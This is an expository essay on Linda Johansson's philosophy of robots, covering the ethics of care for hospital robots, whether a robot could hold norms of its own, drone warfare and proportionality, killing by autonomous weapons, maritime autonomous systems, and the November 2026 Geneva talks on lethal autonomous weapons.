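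Nel Noddings, one of the founders of the ethics of care, had used similar terms in 1984. For her, natural caring comes from affection, as when a mother gets up for a crying baby. Ethical caring takes over when affection is missing, and draws on memories of giving and receiving care. A robot has no such memories and perhaps no affection. Johansson's distinction may help, because a robot that feels nothing for its patients might still be able to act on care as a value.

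Johansson explains why the definition of care matters with the case of a robot that must choose which patient to help first. For example, two patients might ring for the same robot at the same moment during a night shift. Erik has been on the ward for months, is used to the robot and cannot sleep. Maria arrived that afternoon, feels dizzy and wants to get to the bathroom. The robot might go to Erik if care meant attachment, but it should go to Maria, who could fall, if care means responding to need.

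A utilitarian robot would also go to Maria, so this case does not show what the ethics of care adds. The theories differ more clearly if three patients want a glass of water and a fourth, who has dementia, is frightened and calms down only when this robot is there. Adding up well-being might favour the three. The ethics of care gives more weight to the frightened patient, who depends on the robot in a way the others do not, and this seems the better answer.

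The theory is harder to apply when Erik and Maria are in equal pain. Some versions give extra weight to an existing relationship and would send the robot to Erik. No hospital could accept that, because new patients would always wait longest. The robot therefore needs either a rule of fairness from outside the theory or an idea of ethical care that extends equally to strangers. It would also need ordinary medical priorities, since a patient who cannot breathe comes before one who is in pain. After that, the ethics of care may be most useful for deciding how to treat the patient who has to wait. The robot can tell Maria when it will come, call a nurse in the meantime and then come as promised. Johansson concludes only that the theory may suit robots in health care, which is about as much as the case supports.

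Aimee van Wynsberghe, who by Johansson's account may have been the first to connect the ethics of care with robot design, uses the theory differently. In a 2012 paper she combines it with value sensitive design, a method for building moral values into a technology during its design. She writes about the robots of her own time and the near future, for which the designers, rather than the robots, do the moral thinking. The designers of a patient lift, for example, might ask whether a nurse can still hold the patient's hand while the machine works. Johansson is also interested in later robots, which would have to make moral decisions themselves.

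Van Wynsberghe regards the care perspective as "an orientation from which to begin theorizing" rather than a "pre-packaged ethical theory", which raises a difficulty for this plan. If she is right, there may be no finished theory to program into a robot from the top down. The robot would have to learn much of the care perspective from examples, as a student nurse does.

Even a robot that always chose the right patient could harm caregivers by taking over their work. Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and Caregivers*, argues that philosophers had neglected what caring is worth to the people who do it. She examines this using virtue ethics, care ethics and the capabilities approach, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. A son who washes and feeds his mother every day may become more patient and learn to notice what she needs, and he could lose this if a machine did everything. But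 if he is exhausted, a robot that does the lifting might allow him to go on caring for her at home. Vallor allows for both outcomes, so a hospital or a family has to decide which tasks to hand over. Johansson's paper is about how the robot should decide, and even a good answer to that would not settle which tasks it should be given.

### Could a care robot have norms of its own?

Papers III and V together raise the question of whether a robot whose makers give it the ethics of care could still have the autonomy with respect to norms that Johansson thinks crucial for agency.

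It could not if the theory were permanently fixed. The robot would have some freedom in applying its norms, probably more than a robot with a list of rules, because the ethics of care leaves so much to judgement. But it could never conclude that the theory was wrong. A human nurse who follows hospital protocol is different, because she can refuse an instruction she finds cruel, and people blame her if she does not.

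A robot that only started with the theory might do better. People raised in a religion can become autonomous adults, and some of them keep the religion. Similarly, a robot could start with the ethics of care, find that the theory is unfair to new patients, and change its norms for that reason. Letting the robot learn its morality bottom-up would not guarantee the ability to question its norms, since a robot can learn norms and then be unable to question them.

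However, a hospital has good reason not to want such a robot, because the ability to correct an unfair rule would also allow it to decide that some patients are not worth helping. The aims of the two papers are therefore in tension, because the more firmly engineers guarantee a robot's good behaviour, the less independence it has in its norms. This is probably acceptable for a care robot, which can be useful without being a moral agent. If it leaves a patient on the floor, Johnson's analysis fits well, because the patient's family can hold responsible the people who designed it and put it on the ward.

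### Disruptive technology

In the thesis abstract, Johansson describes papers VI and VII, on disruptive technologies, as somewhat aside from the philosophical questions. In paper VI, she and her five co-authors argue that it is difficult to advise on such a technology because the technology and society change each other. A hospital might buy robots to fetch and lift, then hire fewer nurses, and so leave the robots alone with patients at night. The manufacturer would then have to build robots that can choose whom to help first, although nobody had asked for this ability when the hospital bought the original ones.

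Their four principles involve several academic disciplines and call for participation, so engineers would not make the assessment alone. Paper VII combines these results with those of a workshop to develop a method for dealing with disruptive technologies. The title of what appears to be its published version mentions "co-evolutionary scenarios", which are stories about how robots and a society might change together. It also names civil protection, a field that includes rescue work after disasters.

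## Drones, robot soldiers and the laws of war from 2011 onwards

Johansson's writings on war begin with the 2011 paper on drones. She counts lower casualties on the side that has drones as an advantage. But she thinks the same safety can make war seem risk-free, much like a computer game, which is one reason she worries about the threshold for war. She also thinks that drones, more than any other weapon, may determine which moral theory people use to interpret the laws of war, so she wants states to revise these laws or add rules specifically about drones.

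The principle of proportionality is vaguer than the principle of distinction. On distinction, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes Article 48 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires the parties to direct their operations "only against military objectives". A commander may find it hard to tell whether a man in a field is a fighter, but that is mostly a question of fact. Proportionality also requires a value judgement about what counts as "excessive" harm. According to *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (2018), the law leaves such assessments to the discretion of the reasonable military commander, and two reasonable commanders may hold different moral theories.

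### One strike under two moral theories

Here is an example with invented numbers. A drone crew has found a man who is about to lead an attack that would kill ten people in a market. He is in a house with a family of four, who would all die in a strike. The family will go out this evening, but there is a 50 per cent chance the man will escape before then and carry out the attack.

On a consequence-based reading of proportionality, the crew compares expected deaths. A strike now kills the four members of the family, while waiting leads to 0.5 × 10 = 5 expected deaths in the market. Striking leads to fewer expected deaths, so the harm to the family is not excessive and the crew should strike.

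On a duty-based reading, the crew may not decide by counting lives alone. Many duty-based theories allow a strike that kills bystanders as an unintended side effect, but only if those carrying it out have tried hard to spare them. The family threatens nobody, and a gain of one expected life is a poor reason to kill four people who could be out of the house by evening, so the crew should wait. If the attack would kill five hundred people instead of ten, many of these theories would also permit the strike, so the two readings differ most when the numbers are close.

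A drone crew, unlike the pilot of an ordinary jet, cannot cite danger to itself as a reason not to wait until evening. Cruise missiles also keep their crews safe, but van der Linden points out in *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (2016) that drone operators can watch a target for long periods and reassess it at the last moment. Because they can wait, they have to decide how much weight to give the family's lives. This may be why drones make the choice between moral theories more apparent than other weapons do.

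However, the choice of theory settles less than the example suggests. Van der Linden notes that the constant presence of drones terrifies the people living beneath them. If the family's relatives took up arms and killed two people, the strike would lead to six deaths, and the consequence-based reading would also favour waiting. Nobody in the control room can calculate such effects with any confidence, so a crew using this reading will probably count only the deaths it can see.

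### Strawser's duty to use drones

In 2010 Bradley Strawser, one of the philosophers who doubt that robots could act for the right reasons, argued that armies are often obliged to use remotely flown drones. His argument, which Erich Riesen sets out on the Blog of the APA, rests on the principle of unnecessary risk, roughly that a state should not expose its soldiers to needless lethal risk. On this view, if a military is doing something just and could use drones instead of crewed aircraft without a significant loss of capability, it is ethically obliged to use them. A police chief with a bomb-disposal robot has the same kind of reason not to send an officer.

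Strawser's argument applies only to just actions, so it is compatible with Johansson's worry that drones could lower the threshold for going to war. Drones might be the right weapon for a just war and also tempt governments into unjust ones. Because a government buys its drones before anyone knows which wars it will use them in, this temptation counts against building up a large fleet, even if Strawser is right about each just strike.

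Van der Linden gives some evidence that the temptation is real. The American drone campaign in Pakistan peaked in 2010 with 128 confirmed strikes, which killed between 755 and 1,108 people. The campaign was largely secret and had little democratic oversight. When NATO intervened in Libya the next year, President Obama announced American participation without seeking authorization from Congress, and van der Linden thinks this was partly because no ground troops were involved. The administration later argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, partly because American forces faced so little danger. But NATO flew mostly ordinary jets over Libya, so the safety of fighting from the air seems to have made the decision easy, more than the use of drones.

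Riesen replies that the objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that how much the threshold for war drops as fighting becomes safer is an empirical question. He is right that the question is empirical, but this doesn't show that drones are harmless, because each safer weapon may have lowered the threshold a little. Wood (2022) goes further, arguing that states can use autonomous weapons to de-escalate, as an alternative to war that also makes an attack by the other side less likely. This is plausible for a machine that guards a border, but much less so for one that flies across it. The evidence for Johansson's worry is fairly good for small, secret campaigns but weak for full-scale war.

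Strawser does not extend the duty to autonomous weapons, because he thinks the objections to them outweigh it. Riesen thinks the duty should cover them. He argues that a state should also spare soldiers the risk of trauma and guilt if a machine can comply with the laws of war as reliably as the average weapon with a human in control.

### Killing when no soldier is in danger

In Paper II of her doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Systems in Society and War*, Johansson argues that the justification for killing in war "is substantially undermined if robots are used to replace humans to a high extent". She again suggests revising the laws of war or adding to them.

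On a traditional account, which Michael Walzer defended in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), soldiers lose their ordinary protection against attack because they have become dangerous. Each side threatens the other, so each may kill the other, whoever started the war. If one side sends only robots, it might lose this justification for killing, because its enemies no longer threaten the lives of the force they are fighting. In an interview with KTH, Johansson asks whether robots, which are in no danger of losing their lives, "have lost the right to kill human soldiers".

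Suppose six enemy soldiers are about to fire rockets at four armed robots crossing an empty valley. The nearest human on the robots' side is 300 kilometres away. If the robots do nothing, their army will lose some expensive equipment. In peacetime nobody may kill six people to save four vehicles, and the robots cannot claim self-defence because they have no lives to lose. Now suppose the same robots are guarding a convoy with eight human drivers. They may fire, just as a bodyguard may shoot someone who threatens only the client. The justification depends on whether the robots are protecting people, which would explain why Johansson limits her claim to replacement "to a high extent".

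Someone could reply that even the patrol in the empty valley is probably protecting people. If the patrol is there to keep the enemy away from a town, soldiers who destroy it today may shell the town next week. This reply is good when the threat to the town is close but weaker when it is distant, and an invading army could seldom use it. Present law doesn't require human soldiers to be protecting anyone when they kill, and it lets them attack enemy soldiers who are asleep in their barracks. If robots could kill only to protect someone, they would have a much narrower licence than soldiers have now.

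They would also have fewer excuses for killing in haste. Riesen observes that a robot can act cautiously because losing it does no direct moral harm, and that armies are obliged to use non-lethal means when these do not put soldiers at unnecessary risk. He mentions John Canning's hope for a machine that would target weapons instead of people. The patrol in the valley could aim at the rocket launchers and risk losing a robot or two. Riesen considers this a reason to develop autonomous weapons. It is compatible with Johansson's claim, since a robot does not need permission to kill in order to disable rocket launchers.

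Jeff McMahan rejects the idea that danger alone gives soldiers a right to kill. On his view, as van der Linden presents it, whether someone is liable to attack depends on whose cause is just. Soldiers in a war of aggression have no moral right to kill the defenders, while the defenders may kill them even in their sleep. A defending country's robots could therefore kill invaders even if nobody on their side of the battlefield was at risk. The invaders' robots could not rightly kill defenders, but neither could the invaders' human soldiers, so replacing those soldiers with robots would take away no right.

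McMahan's view explains well why a bank robber does not gain a right to shoot the guards once they start shooting at him. If the view is correct, much of the problem in paper II disappears, though the just side still shouldn't kill people it could safely stop in another way. But the view is hard to use as a basis for law, because both armies usually believe their cause is just. Johansson's argument is therefore more convincing about the law, which gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill, than about the morality of killing.

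In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) imagines a war in which robots have replaced all the soldiers on both sides. They fight in a zone without civilians, and the nations have agreed in advance to accept the result. Madock uses the case to argue against theories that would forbid autonomous weapons even here, where they would harm nobody, and not to propose such a war. The case also shows that Johansson's difficulty depends on robots facing people. The difficulty would disappear for as long as the losers kept their promise. If they took up arms after losing their last robot, the winning robots would face human soldiers while having no human comrades of their own to protect.

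If robots became moral agents whose lives mattered, they could also justify fighting on grounds of self-defence. But Sparrow pointed out, in the argument about killer robots that Simpson and Müller (2015) discuss in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, that sending robots to war instead of people would then bring no moral gain.

Simpson and Müller think the decisive question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some killer robots would do so. They compare such weapons with bridges and medicines, for which public authorities decide how much risk of failure is tolerable. Fairness also matters when an army sends robots on patrol to save the lives of ten soldiers. If the robots mistake farmers for fighters more often than soldiers would, the army has shifted risk from people who joined it to civilians.

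### Drone operators in 2014

In the same 2014 KTH interview, Johansson asks whether someone on the other side of the earth may attack drone operators. The traditional account seems to permit this, since an operator in Nevada is as dangerous to a fighter in the target zone as a pilot overhead would be. Operators in uniform are also combatants under the law. This is an unattractive consequence, because operators go home in the evening to civilian neighbourhoods. Van der Linden finds nothing inherently wrong with killing by remote control, but thinks it tends to turn the whole world into a conflict zone. An attacker would still have to obey the rules on distinction and proportionality, so bombing an operator's street could be a crime even if the operator was a legitimate target.

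Johansson is also concerned about how drone work affects operators. They may track a person from a safe distance for days, perhaps a week, before they strike, and she says their post-traumatic stress may be as severe as a regular soldier's. Van der Linden thinks this long surveillance makes drone killing wrong in itself, because the operators come to see the target as a person rather than a threat. This seems too strong, since the same surveillance may reveal that the target is a civilian. Riesen's proposal to leave the work to machines would spare the operators, but it would also remove people who might have had doubts about a strike.

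The interview also covers "secret war", fought with few troops and little transparency. Its figures for civilian deaths in Pakistan vary widely. One estimate is that drones had killed between 2,200 and 3,300 people there since 2004, about 400 of them civilians, while Pakistan's Ministry of Defense counted only 67 civilian deaths since 2008. The periods differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Van der Linden reports that by October 2014 researchers had named only 703 of 2,379 people killed in Pakistan, and voters cannot judge whether a campaign is proportionate without knowing who died.

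Johansson expects militaries to move to autonomy partly to save money. An operator who now controls one drone will control two, and when both need a quick decision, it becomes easy to leave one to the computer. "Man becomes the weakest link," she says. Nobody in this scenario decides to build an autonomous weapon, so a law that banned only weapons designed to be autonomous would not cover these drones.

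### Robots at sea

Johansson returned to the subject in 2018 with "Ethical Aspects of Military Maritime and Aerial Autonomous Systems", published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Tärnholm and Liwång (2022), in *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*, cite the article for the point that underwater systems often need more autonomy than others because communication is harder there. They also quote its warning about "humans voluntarily stepping out of the decision loop", a concern she already had in 2014.

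Humans may be unable to supervise an autonomous weapon under water. Tärnholm and Liwång imagine an armed underwater vehicle that travels from one country to a harbour in another to attack certain ships. It works for three weeks without human contact, in an area with fishing boats, a demilitarized zone and a neutral neighbour. If the two countries agreed a ceasefire on the twelfth day, there might be no way to call it back. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) think an effective uncrewed submarine has to be able to operate autonomously, because transmitting anything risks revealing its presence and position. Keeping a human in control is more feasible on the surface.

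Tärnholm and Liwång also adopt the 2018 article's assumption that war is not necessarily unethical as long as those who fight follow the law of armed conflict. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 paper, because if the meaning of the law depends on the reader's moral theory, two commanders could both claim to follow it while only one spares the family in the house. *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* describes a commitment to the laws of war as only minimal, and asks states that use drones to hold themselves to a higher standard.

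The article may also offer a way to reduce this tension. Tärnholm and Liwång cite it for rule-utilitarianism, which judges an action by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results overall. A rule allowing crews to strike whenever their own estimates favoured it might work badly, because crews would tend to overestimate the danger from the target. A rule requiring them to wait whenever waiting put none of their own people at risk might save more lives over many strikes. If so, a theory based only on consequences would require the crew to spare the family, as the duty-based reading does. The vague word "excessive" would still need an interpretation, but rule-utilitarianism would provide a method for choosing one.

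Sparrow and Lucas expect robots to have fewer problems with distinction at sea than on land, and note that there is virtually no legitimate commercial traffic beneath the surface. Hard cases remain, such as an enemy ship that is trying to surrender, a neutral warship, or a merchant ship carrying enemy troops. Proportionality is also harder to judge than the small number of civilians suggests, since Sparrow and Lucas think an ethical judgement must consider environmental damage and deaths among enemy sailors.

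Sparrow and Lucas also discuss sailors' duty to rescue people lost at sea, including enemies, when they can do so without endangering their own ship and crew. This duty has no direct counterpart in land warfare. A ship without a crew has nobody aboard to endanger, so the duty may apply to it especially strictly. But a vessel that cannot pick anyone up may have no such duty, and a navy could avoid the obligation by leaving out the equipment. It would be better to settle this before navies order many such vessels, as Sparrow and Lucas recommend. Because an autonomous torpedo is much like a mobile mine, and nobody expects a mine to rescue survivors, they also ask whether an armed robot counts as a vessel or as a weapon.

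### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States have not yet agreed on the kind of rules Johansson asked for, but they have decided to start work on some. On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The states did not commit to making it binding. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said the 128 participating states would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years.

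Even a strong agreement on autonomous weapons would cover only part of what Johansson wanted. Her 2011 proposal was about remotely flown drones, which fall outside such an agreement as long as a person really decides on each attack. Rules on how a weapon may select its targets would also do little about the lower threshold for war. The agreement could help more with the problems in paper II and the 2014 interview, for example by limiting how many drones one operator may supervise, or by requiring a robot that is not protecting anyone to try disabling the enemy's weapons first.

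Activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and ABC News reports that both want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus, so either country could also block the text in 2028.
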